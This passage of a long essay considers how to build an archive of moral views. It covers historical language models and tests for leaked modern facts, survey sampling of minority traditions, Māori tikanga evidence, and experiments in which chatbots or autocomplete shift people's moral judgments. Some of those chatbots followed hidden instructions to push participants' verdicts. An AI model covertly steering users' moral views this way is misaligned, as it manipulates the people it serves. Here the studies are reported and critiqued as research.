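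2. The researchers take a psychologists' dictionary of words associated with ten moral categories, such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. They add an equal number of emotionally neutral words to stand for what is not moral.
3. They average the embeddings of the words in each group.
4. They measure how far the word of interest lies from each average, and convert the distances into probabilities.

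The conversion uses this formula:

p(group | word) = exp(−distance to that group's average) ÷ sum of exp(−distance) over all groups

As a hypothetical example, if "slavery" were at a distance of 1.0 from the average of the negative moral words and 1.2 from the average of the positive ones, the method would give it a 55% probability of being negative. Xie and colleagues use the formula to estimate first whether a word is morally relevant, then whether it is positive or negative, and finally which of the ten categories it belongs to.

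In the early 1800s, the word "slavery" lay near the border between virtue and vice. It moved towards vice over the next two centuries, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved from negative associations with subversion to positive ones with fairness.

The method performs well on its own dictionary. When Xie and colleagues left out one dictionary word at a time and classified it using the 1990s embeddings, they correctly labeled it positive or negative 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and chose the right category out of ten 59% of the time. Comparisons with people give weaker support. The scores had a correlation of 0.43 with modern ratings of how pleasant words are, but a word like "dessert" can be pleasant without being moral. The scores also broadly matched a 2013 Pew survey of moral attitudes in 40 countries, though that comparison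 covered only eight topics. None of these tests compares the scores with what readers in 1850 thought.

The border position of "slavery" could mean that writers were ambivalent, or that some fiercely defended slavery and others fiercely attacked it, because the average would look much the same. Its later fall could mean that people changed their minds or that abolitionists published more books. Words also change meaning. "Gay" became a moral term in the scores largely because it came to refer to homosexuality in the 1930s, so the change does not show that people began to moralise about something they had previously ignored.

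Ramezani and colleagues' later method also uses a word's context, which should help to separate its meanings. But it still cannot distinguish a change in people's moral views from a change in who published. Neither method yields reasons, whereas a language model can produce a verdict and a reason for it.

### Models that have read nothing recent

A historical language model is one trained only on text from before a cutoff date. Asking an ordinary model to write as if it were 1914 would be much cheaper than training a historical one, so Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested that first. They gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905–1914 to continue. A program that estimates when a text was written mostly dated the results to the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty period examples instead of one did not help.

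They then fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, by training it further on about 200 period passages, which cost $29.50. The results were much better, but experts could still often tell the difference. Given four answers to the same question, one of them a real period text, they picked the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Earlier, when asked only whether an answer was anachronistic, experts had found it very hard to judge, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound.

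The later *Chronologic* results suggest that newer models write more convincing period prose, but these models were still trained on text about later events. Underwood and colleagues concluded that reliable simulation may require training a model from scratch on period text. Their own attempt, GPT-1914, matched period style well but did not reliably produce coherent arguments.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on text from 1700 to 1913. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from the scanned text, which left about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also built the model's vocabulary of tokens from the old text. They then trained the model to predict the next token, making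 about two and a half passes through the collection.

After training on historical text, a model can only continue a passage. Developers usually make it answer questions through instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of requests and good replies. This can bring modern views back in, because text from 1913 contains no examples written for a chatbot and developers have to get them from people today or from modern models. If a modern model writes the reply to a question about whether wives should obey their husbands, the historical model may learn a present-day attitude along with the format, even if developers remove modern facts from the reply.

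Luo and colleagues build each reply from a passage written before 1914. Apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this", a reply may use only words from its passage, and a program discards any that break the rule. Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 replies, and people checked them. The researchers then trained their 1913 model to write questions for a larger set of 287,860 examples. This method keeps modern wording out of the replies, but modern models still judged which examples were good enough to keep, so modern taste may have influenced the selection.

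The largest comparable model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930, including books, newspapers and court cases. Yakura and colleagues explain that its developers transcribed the scans with older text-recognition software because modern AI tools can insert present-day facts into old text. The developers were less strict when teaching the model to converse. According to Luo and colleagues, they relied on feedback from a modern AI system for that step.

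### Testing for leaks

Leakage is the presence of information from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues test for it with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They first measure how unexpected a model finds each event's description:

bits per byte = −ln(probability the model gives the text) ÷ (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

A higher number means the text is less expected. For historical models, the numbers rise around the cutoff and stay higher afterwards, while for Llama 3.1, a modern model, they stay roughly flat.

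The second test consists of direct questions about 1,744 of the events. After instruction tuning, TypewriterLM gave a correct year and correct details for at most 0.1% of events after its cutoff. It did so for only 6.2% of events before the cutoff, so it might have read later facts and failed to recall them. The result for talkie is more reassuring because it met the same standard on 34.5% of the earlier questions and none of the later ones, although it has elsewhere correctly identified who was US president in 1936.

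Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the library catalogue dated by the year the series began. A 1960s volume of a journal founded in 1890 can therefore pass a 1913 filter.

A collection can pass a test for late material and still contain some, as Liu's Chinese model shows. Liu scored how poorly the model predicted chronicles of events before and after 1840, relative to a modern model. The later events scored 1.38 times as high as those up to 1820, while the ratio for general-purpose modern models was about 1.00. None of the tests revealed the late books and notes that Liu already knew were in the training text. The scores also began to rise before 1840, because the court records that dominate the later part of the collection end in 1820, so the test mainly detected which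 records the model was trained on.

All these tests concern events and facts, but people building an archive of moral judgments need to know whether modern values have leaked into a model. Luo and colleagues say this is hard to detect because someone would have to elicit particular answers and judge them. A model could lack any information about the Civil Rights Act and still give a suspiciously modern answer about race. The best check would be to compare its answers with recorded judgments from the time. The same uncertainty arises in *ProgressGym*, which applies historical models to changes in values over centuries.

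### Talking to a model from 1930

Historical models can affect what people today believe about the past. Yakura and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by randomly assigning 240 people in the United States and Britain to interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much people valued these traits 20 years ago and about 100 years ago. They then chatted with the model and tried to predict its moral verdicts and reasons on four subjects, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. After another conversation, they repeated the ratings.

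| Average rating | talkie, before | talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People about 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Today minus 100 years ago | −0.80 | +0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

Belief in moral decline almost vanished in the talkie group because its members lowered their opinion of the past, while their ratings of people today hardly changed. The difference between the groups was 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15), so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

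It is less clear that the participants became more accurate. The surveys behind the illusion of moral decline do not reach back 100 years, so nobody can check the new rating against answers from the 1920s. Participants may have rated the past lower because talkie disapproved of things they accept, not because they learned that people then cared less about kindness. The two models also differ in size and style, not just cutoff. For the prediction task, the researchers chose one answer per question from many samples, favouring the position the model took most often. This made the game fair, but it showed participants only one position per question from a period full of disagreement.

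The experiment also did not test how long the effect lasted. Even so, a change this large after a session of about 22 minutes suggests that an archive should be careful about letting readers chat with a model of its contents. Showing the dated documents beside each answer would be safer.

### What text leaves out

The most basic missing information is who held a view. A forum username rarely comes with an age or an occupation, and most text collections keep no information about authors. A reader who finds a post defending early separation of calves cannot tell whether the writer owns a dairy farm. An answer from a historical model is even harder to attribute, since it blends the writing of many people.

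Text also cannot show how many people held a view. One campaigner may write 500 posts while 500 people who disagree write nothing. A popular sermon and an unsold pamphlet from before 1900 might each survive in one copy. No quantity of newspapers can replace surveys, which also count people who would never have written about the subject.

Surveys also get insincere answers, but an interviewer can promise confidentiality and ask again a month later. A newspaper editor in 1890 wrote for a proprietor and for readers who could cancel their subscriptions. Forum users may exaggerate to win approval or invent a dilemma for fun. People may also tolerate at home a practice they condemn in print. Private letters and diaries sometimes reveal this, but mostly for people whose families thought their papers worth keeping.

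The views of people who wrote nothing are the hardest to recover. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51% of the pages in C4, a collection of web text from 2019, were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted about one page for every thirty American ones. Many websites use servers abroad, so this understates how much Indians wrote, but foreign hosting is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

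Some people who could not write appear in the record because someone else wrote down their words. TypewriterLM's collection includes proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, where servants and labourers gave evidence. The proceedings make up only 0.07% of the text. The speakers were also answering lawyers' questions in front of a judge, sometimes with their own lives at stake.

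## Sampling people and including minority traditions

Interviewers can reach people who would never have written anything down, but archive builders have to decide whom to interview. They have two aims, which need different samples. One is to estimate how common a view is, such as what share of adults in 2026 think it wrong to take a calf from its mother. This requires a random sample, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. The other is to record every serious view at least once, with the best reasons its holders can give. A dozen well-chosen people may be more useful for this second aim than a thousand random ones.

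Suppose the builders draw a random sample of 10,000 from the world's adults, and one adult in 1,000 belongs to a tradition that forbids harming animals. About 10 of its members will be in the sample, though chance could easily make it 5 or 15. The margin of error for a percentage is widest when opinion is evenly split:

margin of error (at 95% confidence) = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of people)

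A random sample of 10 people from a tradition has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points at 95% confidence. If half of them condemned separating calves from their mothers early, the share of the whole tradition that condemns it could be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths. A margin of 5 points requires a sample of 385 people. A view that only one person in 10,000 holds has a 37% chance of being missed even in a sample of 10,000.

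### What oversampling costs

The usual remedy is oversampling, or interviewing more members of a small group than its share of the population would justify. If the builders give the tradition 400 of the 10,000 places, 4% of the sample comes from 0.1% of the population. To correct the world estimate, they then have to weight each answer by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each member of the tradition gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.04 = 0.025, and everyone else gets 0.999 ÷ 0.96 = 1.041.

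Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss by the effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a package of survey-weighting software, gives his formula in a form equivalent to this:

effective sample = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

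Here the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 10,396, so the effective sample is 100,000,000 ÷ 10,396, or about 9,620. The margin of error for the world rises from 0.98 to 1.00 points, while the margin for the tradition falls from 31 to 4.9. This is a very good trade-off, but it gets worse with each tradition the builders add. The figures below assume that each tradition has one adult in 1,000 and that nobody belongs to two.

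| Traditions with 400 places each | Places left for everyone else | Effective sample for the world | Margin of error for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.98 points |
| 1 | 9,600 | 9,620 | 1.00 points |
| 10 | 6,000 | 6,120 | 1.25 points |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,080 | 2.15 points |

*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) suggests a compromise that gives each group places in proportion to the square root of its population share. With only two groups, the tradition would get about 307 places. But if the builders divided everyone else into 100 equal groups, the same rule would give it about 32. The tradition's allocation therefore depends heavily on which groups the builders recognise, and they cannot settle that choice with statistics.

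Undersampling a large group does far more damage than oversampling a small one. If half the population lives in the countryside but only 5% of the sample does, the effective size of a sample of 10,000 falls to about 1,900, because the few rural answers need such large weights. Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing altogether.

Kish's formula also assumes that the people who answered resemble the rest of their group. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) drops this assumption and calculates how large a simple random sample would have the same total error, counting bias as well as random error. By this measure, an estimate that is ten points off is no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 25 people, even if a million took part. Researchers could calculate this for vaccination because they had a benchmark for the true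 rate. Nobody has an official count of people who think early separation is wrong, so an archive could report a large effective sample while its estimates are badly inaccurate.

### Finding the members of a small group

Builders can oversample a minority tradition only if they can find its members. For Pew Research Center's *Jewish Americans in 2020* (2021), the survey firm Westat had no official figures on where Jewish Americans live, because the US government does not classify people by religion. Westat used estimates from Brandeis University and Pew's earlier surveys to sort areas by their likely share of Jewish residents, and sampled the areas with higher shares more heavily. It still needed 68,398 screening interviews to reach 4,718 Jewish adults. If a tradition included one adult in 1,000 and its members were spread evenly through the population, finding 385 of them would take about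 385,000 interviews.

The margin of error for the 4,718 Jewish adults was 3.0 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,070 people. The difference in sample size is due to the survey's complex design and weighting. Builders who oversample by neighbourhood should therefore plan for many more interviews than they would need with a simple random sample.

Researchers who sample a minority tradition have to decide who belongs to it. In one survey, Pew counted 4,718 people as Jewish, including 882 who did not identify as Jewish by religion but considered themselves Jewish in some other way, for example through their family. Pew interviewed another 1,163 people with a Jewish background or affinity but left them out of the total. An archive should store people's answers to each question about membership, because a later reader may define membership differently.

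Another problem was that men in Orthodox households answered the survey more often than random selection would explain. Pew adjusted the weights to restore the balance between the sexes, but the estimate will still be biased if the Orthodox women who answered differ from those who left it to a male relative.

### Who is missing from existing samples

In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) criticised psychologists for making claims about human beings from samples drawn entirely from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They reviewed comparisons between populations and concluded that results vary substantially and that the usual subjects are outliers. An earlier draft, *Weird People* (2009), lists fairness and moral reasoning among the areas covered, so an archive cannot treat American students' moral judgments as a fair approximation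 of everyone's.

Online panels cover more countries but underrepresent some groups. Hadfield and Konya examined seven rounds of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which averaged about 1,075 people in some 59 countries. They calculated that an average round had an effective sample of only 189 when matched to the world's population by country, gender and age. Weighting alone would leave about 350. The rest of the loss comes from respondents who didn't belong to any group the researchers could match to population figures, so it may partly reflect the matching rather than the survey. The effective sample was even smaller, about 96, when they compared people by country and by whether they lived in a town or the countryside, because online surveys reach so few rural people.

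The World Values Survey, with its random national samples, does much better on this measure, at about 5,700 for an average wave. But it covers fewer countries, and the answers of Canadians and Thais can't tell us what people think in a country where nobody was interviewed. No one can draw a random sample of the world, because no complete list of its population exists. Archive builders would have to combine national samples and state which countries are missing.

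AI researchers have tried to broaden the group of people whose preferences they use to train chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated replies from 21 language models. Participants described their values in their own words and could do the same for their ethnicity and religion, an approach that would suit an archive. The researchers also set up separate studies in 33 countries so that places with many online workers would not dominate the sample.

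However, all the participants spoke English and were recruited through Prolific, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. More than 40% came from Britain or the United States, according to Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) in *PLURAL*. This was partly deliberate, because Prolific could supply census-matched samples only in those two countries.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of people matters. They drew random groups of participants, picked the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. A model chosen by 100 white Americans suited the American sample as a whole at least as well as one chosen by a representative group of 100, but it suited non-white participants less well. An archive that published only overall averages could hide similar harm to minority groups.

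Newer datasets are larger but not much broader. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India made more than 233,000 comparisons between chatbot replies. For each country, it includes a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. This design is good for comparing the five countries, but it leaves out Africa entirely.

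Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by starting from the joint European and World Values Survey data. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn their answers into about 500,000 examples, each with a user's dilemma, a reply the respondent would supposedly prefer and one they would not. The examples preserve much of the original information. A program that guessed which of five countries a respondent came from was right 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the examples, compared with 20% by chance.

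The models generated about 250 examples per respondent, inventing both the dilemmas and the replies. The only human judgments are the original survey answers, so an archive should keep those. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in five countries to check the resulting chatbots, but they had to drop Malaysia and Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there. Synthetic data can therefore make a dataset look broad even when its makers cannot find enough people in some countries to check it.

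### Recording a tradition as well as its members

Four hundred interviews would show how members of a tradition differ, but they might not show what the tradition teaches, since many members know only part of it. A recent legal case in New Zealand shows how experts can create a dated record of a largely oral moral tradition.

Peter Ellis, a childcare worker convicted in 1993 of sexual offences against children, died in September 2019 before the Supreme Court could hear his last appeal. The judges had to decide whether the appeal should continue, and they asked the lawyers whether tikanga was relevant. Tikanga is the Māori system of values, principles and practices that determine right conduct. Ellis was not Māori, but the question was whether tikanga should help shape the law that applies to everyone.

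Lawyers for both sides arranged a two-day meeting of tikanga experts in December 2019. On the first day the experts talked among themselves, with Māori lawyers to help on legal points. On the second they explained their conclusions to the lawyers in the case. Mead and Temara (2020) then wrote the *Statement of Tikanga*, which all the experts at the meeting supported. It concludes that the case should continue, because an accusation of wrongdoing affects the standing of a person and their family even after the person dies. The Supreme Court of New Zealand let the appeal proceed by three votes to two, and *Ellis v R* (2022) gives the judges' reasons. The court later overturned the convictions.

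#### Who may speak, and who disagrees

Mead and Temara begin by stating their descent, teachers and positions, and they name seven other experts. According to the judges, none of the experts had any connection to Ellis, the complainants or their families. This identifies the source of the views much better than "Māori believe" does, because a reader in 2050 can look up who these people were and ask who was absent.

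The experts could say what tikanga requires, but not how many Māori would agree. Mead and Temara say that colonisation has left many Māori unfamiliar with tikanga. A random sample of Māori in 2019 might well have given different answers about the appeal, and neither result would have made the other wrong. An archive should therefore hold both expert statements and survey answers, and should not use an expert's statement to infer the views of people who were not asked.

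The statement records that some of those present feared courts would misappropriate tikanga and apply it wrongly, and then gives the group's consensus. But it does not name them or record how many changed their minds. The judges' decision is a better model for recording dissent. Its summary attributes each point to named judges, and the two who would have stopped the appeal give their reasons at length. Archivists could ask experts to do the same, by listing who accepts each statement and letting those who don't accept it add their own.

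Builders should also look for dissent beyond the recognised authorities, who are often older people with a position to protect. They might interview younger members, women in traditions where men usually speak, and people who have left. These interviews should appear beside the experts' account, labelled with the speakers' own descriptions of themselves, because a former member's view of a teaching is evidence about the tradition but not a statement on its behalf.

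#### Collecting evidence from many speakers

A second project, *Kei raro i ngā tarutaru, ko ngā tuhinga o ngā tupuna* (Coates and Irwin-Easthope, 2023), recorded the same tradition very differently, by gathering what witnesses had said about tikanga in New Zealand's courts and in the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown. According to the Māori Law Review (2023), Coates, Irwin-Easthope and their colleagues reviewed more than 800 written statements, most of them from the mid-1980s to 2021. They did not restrict the evidence by a witness's experience or descent, so people whose knowledge came from daily life appear alongside scholars.

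They generally give each named speaker's iwi (tribe), because the principles of tikanga are widely shared but practice varies locally. When a reviewer had worked on a case, someone else handled its evidence. The collection is broader than the 2020 statement and shows more of the local variation. Its weakness is that the witnesses were answering particular legal questions, often in a dispute, and nobody had asked them to explain the system as a whole.

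The two documents are not fully independent, because Coates represented Ellis and both she and Irwin-Easthope attended the 2019 meeting. Their methods still complement each other. An archive could start by collecting existing testimony, then ask a panel what is missing or wrong.

#### Oral teaching and ritual

Mead and Temara say that knowledge of tikanga passes down through oratory, songs, chants, genealogies, proverbs and stories, and through seeing it practised. A transcript would lose much of this. Tāmati Kruger, a witness quoted by Coates and Irwin-Easthope, says that tikanga is difficult to write down because Māori traditions are "predominantly aural and practical".

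For a song or ceremony, the record should include the date, place, occasion and participants, and a recording if the performers allow it. It also needs an explanation from someone entitled to give one, because a film of a ritual does not show which parts the participants regard as obligatory. Any claim about the age of the song or ceremony should go in a separate field that names the person who made it.

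Some teachings should stay out of the archive, such as certain incantations meant for a small group of trained experts. The archive can note that restricted material exists and who holds it, so that later readers don't mistake the gap for ignorance. The community should control what else the archive records about it.

#### Terms without an equivalent

The nurse's question about calves would be hard to translate into Māori. "Wrong" could be translated as *hara*, but Mead and Temara explain that a hara violates tikanga and creates an imbalance that somebody has to put right. A person who called taking a calf a hara would be saying more than the nurse's word "wrong" conveys. This would undermine any comparison of percentages between the two languages, which is the problem of measurement invariance again.

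Mead and Temara keep the Māori terms and explain them with a story. A dog bit an elderly woman visiting its owners and drew blood, which is sacred. The owners recognised the *hara* and gave her a valuable piece of greenstone. She had the right to a ritual seizure of their property but accepted the gift, and the matter became *ea*, or settled. Mead and Temara add that a matter can be *ea* even if someone remains unhappy, for instance after a chief has ruled on a dispute. So "reconciled" and "satisfied" are not reliable translations, which a dictionary entry alone might not have shown.

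Another central term is *mana*. The language expert Mary Boyce, quoted in RNZ's *Can the courts measure mana?*, translates it as "power, authority, prestige and effectiveness". Mead and Temara add that people inherit some mana and earn the rest, that an accusation alone can reduce it, and that it outlasts death. Their conclusion about Ellis depends on the last two points, which a translator could easily lose by choosing "prestige".

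An archive should keep the original word in the original recording, several possible translations with the translators' names, and at least one case where the term applies and one where it does not. People can still disagree about how to use a term after it has been explained. The Crown's lawyers argued that stopping the appeal was the way to restore ea, the opposite of what the experts had concluded.

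### Whether repugnant views belong

A broad search for moral views will find people who sincerely believe that some ethnic groups deserve fewer rights. One reason to leave out their answers is that publishing them could hurt those groups and make the views seem respectable. Another is that an AI company might train a model on the whole archive, and every record could then have some influence on the model. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback, since some people's preferences conflict with the interests of others.

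The reasons to include repugnant views are stronger for an archive that serves as evidence. If the staff deleted racist answers from a random sample, 2026 would look more tolerant than it was, and a reader in 2050 would underestimate how far opinion had moved. The staff might also delete views that they wrongly judged repugnant. British colonial courts refused to recognise customs that they found "repugnant to justice and morality". The majority in *Ellis v R* rejected that test, and one of them, Justice Glazebrook, wrote that it assumed the superiority of Western values. She was deciding how courts should treat a tradition and did not argue that every opinion deserves respect. But recording a view commits an archive to much less than recognising a custom commits a court, so an archive has even less reason to require approval.

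Sincere answers should therefore stay in the sample whatever their content, and be counted in the published percentages. The archive can restrict access to the full text of an answer if it threatens anyone or identifies a victim. Kirk and colleagues went further and released their conversations unmoderated for safety researchers to study. But they judged only 0.06% of the material toxic, and an archive that sought out extreme views would contain much more toxic material.

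An archive can include a view without oversampling the people who hold it. A movement that calls for violence against its neighbours has no claim to 400 places, and a few careful interviews would preserve its reasoning. Builders should be open about this choice, because "serious view" is a vague standard. A workable standard is that somebody sincerely holds the view, can give reasons for it and can say what it would require of them. Many repugnant views would meet this standard, but a company that wants to train a model can then apply its own filter and take responsibility for it.

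### Whether some people should count for more

Rawls wanted to learn from competent judges, and an archive should arguably give extra weight to people who know the facts and reason carefully. Someone who doesn't know how dairy farms work seems a poor guide to whether the farms' practices are wrong. Hadfield and Konya count every person equally in their main index, but they acknowledge that this is a moral choice and that a survey about adapting to climate change, for example, might reasonably weight countries by how vulnerable they are.

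Giving the most competent respondents extra weight would be a mistake in the main estimates. If the aim is to find out what share of people hold a view, a result that counts some people ten times does not measure that share. The weighting would also make the estimates less precise. Suppose the builders gave the most competent tenth of 10,000 respondents ten times the weight of the others. That tenth would supply more than half of the total weight, and the effective sample would fall to about 3,300. If the aim is to record each view once, weights have no role.

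The case for competence is stronger when someone uses the archive to work out what is right, but it still matters what a person is competent in. Mead and Temara are authorities on what tikanga requires, but that does not make their moral judgment sounder, just as knowing about calves does not make a vet's moral judgment sounder. People with the most schooling, whom existing samples already over-represent, would probably do well on a general test of competence. Kirk and colleagues raise the possibility that people's position in society may affect their authority to say what counts as harm, which could favour people who would do badly on such a test.

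As with Rawls's other conditions, the builders can record the facts and leave the choice of weights to users. If they store each participant's training, relevant experience and answers to a few factual questions, a philosopher who trusts well-informed judges can calculate a second set of weights that favors them.

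## Detecting and limiting AI influence on the answers

Even a perfectly representative sample will mislead readers if AI has shaped the answers, either by changing what respondents think or by writing the answers for them. Suppose a man in Leeds discusses dairy farming with a chatbot in February, comes to think it wrong to take calves from their mothers, and says so to an interviewer in March. The record of what he thinks is still accurate. But if another respondent pastes the calf question into a chatbot and submits the reply unread, that answer may not be anybody's view.

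A reader in 2050 can still learn from the man's record what somebody thought in 2026, though not what he would have thought without AI. They can learn neither from the pasted reply. Some cases fall in between. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes AI use that affects how people reach an answer from use that affects only how they word it. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct their grammar has reached the verdict alone, while someone who asks it for arguments halfway through a questionnaire may not have.

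### Chatbots that change moral views

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

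| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Cohen's d expresses such changes in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Among the 26 people who heard arguments in both directions, d was 1.58 for strictness and 0.74 for leniency just after the chat. Two weeks later it was 2.27 and 1.04, although the abstract gives 2.07 instead of 2.27. The abstract also says the effect grew, but the ratings did not differ significantly between the two occasions, so the study is evidence only that the change lasted.

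Regression to the mean could explain the change in ratings without persuasion. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, and vice versa, and the chatbot always pushed in the direction that ratings would have drifted anyway. The average rating stayed flat in the neutral rounds, but it began near the middle of the scale, so this does little to rule out regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses excluded it, but choosing the direction at random would have been a better test. They also compared how far ratings moved in the persuasive and neutral rounds. After they removed two outliers, the difference at two weeks was only just significant (p = 0.043).

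Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoid this problem by assigning people to chatbots at random. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One followed deontological principles, which judge acts by moral rules, and the other followed utilitarian principles, which judge them by their overall consequences. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and then gave their own verdict on each. In ten dilemmas a harmful act produces the better outcome overall, and in the other ten it does not. This allows researchers to calculate two separate scores:

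utilitarian score = share of harmful acts rejected when the outcome is worse − share rejected when it is better

deontological score = share rejected when the outcome is better ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

If someone rejects nine of the ten harmful acts that lead to worse outcomes and five of the ten that lead to better ones, their utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and their deontological score is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

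In the first experiment, 124 people answered alone, talked with a chatbot a week later, and answered alone again two weeks after that. Each chatbot raised the score for its own principles and left the other score about the same. Just after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. There was no control group without a chatbot, but retesting alone is very unlikely to have moved two similar groups in different directions.

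The second experiment, with 274 Americans, did include a group that answered alone, and again each chatbot raised the matching score. Participants then judged 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, on subjects such as abortion, vaccination and gun control. The deontological chatbot appeared to make people less willing to vote for each of the 11 by raising their deontological scores. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind. These are statistical estimates of one path of influence, and people whose scores rose may have differed in other ways. If the result holds, asking people whether they have discussed calves with a chatbot will miss some of the influence chatbots have had on their views about calves.

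Lyu and colleagues take the two-week results as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. Participants may also have remembered their earlier verdicts on the same dilemmas and wanted to be consistent. An archive could check this by asking about new cases at the later interview.

Both teams gave their chatbots a view to promote, so the experiments show what such a system can do, not what ordinary chatbots have done to the public. Ordinary chatbots often present several sides, and might move different people in different directions without changing the average. But people also consult them for years rather than for an afternoon. The 53 participants in Hong Kong are too few and too similar to reliably estimate the size of the effect anywhere else. Taken together with the larger experiments, the Hong Kong results seem sufficient to conclude that a chatbot can shift moral judgments for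 at least two weeks, but not to estimate how far chatbots have already shifted them.

### Suggestions while people write

Autocomplete suggestions can shift people's views even without a conversation with AI. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions, some alone and others with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. For example, a participant who typed "In my view" on the death penalty might see a suggested ending that called for abolition on constitutional grounds (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). People who saw such suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, and about three-quarters of them thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

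Even participants who accepted none of the AI's suggestions moved towards its position, according to Science News. The assistant also influenced participants more than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text did, so part of the effect probably came from writing with the assistant.

If respondents type their reasons on a phone that suggests how to finish their sentences, the suggestions may change their views. Archive builders should turn suggestions off on devices they provide, or let people speak their answers. AI interviewers, such as the one Klingefjord and colleagues used for their moral graph, may also change respondents' views.

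Warning participants about AI bias may not help. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, and it made no difference. Warnings worked better in other experiments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive on economic policy when Americans had heard that it was biased against their party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that warnings about errors reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI assistant. People may need a concrete reason to distrust the AI. But judging economic policy and spotting errors are both different from moral judgment, so people building an archive should not rely on a warning to protect its answers.

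### The lock-in hypothesis

Over the years, AI influence could also form a feedback loop in which developers train models on what people say, people adopt views from the models, and developers train the next models on what people then say. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop will reduce the variety of beliefs until a population settles on false beliefs that are hard to correct, even with contrary evidence.

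Their mathematical model has a group of people who each make noisy measurements of some unknown quantity. An AI system combines everyone's stated beliefs and reports the result, and each person treats the report as independent evidence. But the report already contains that person's own belief, so they count it twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. Whether the group goes wrong depends on this product:

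number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

Trust of 1 means giving someone else's stated belief as much credit as one's own. Everybody converges on the truth if the product is 1 or less, but becomes confident of something false if it is above 1. With 100 people, trust above 0.1 on both sides is enough to cause false confidence.

But the people in the model cannot talk to one another or check facts elsewhere, and Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each person may fall as the group grows. Moral questions also may not have measurable answers to converge on. The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them repeatedly consult an AI authority about four contested topics. Opinion ended near one extreme every time. This could only reflect how that language model plays a person who trusts an authority.

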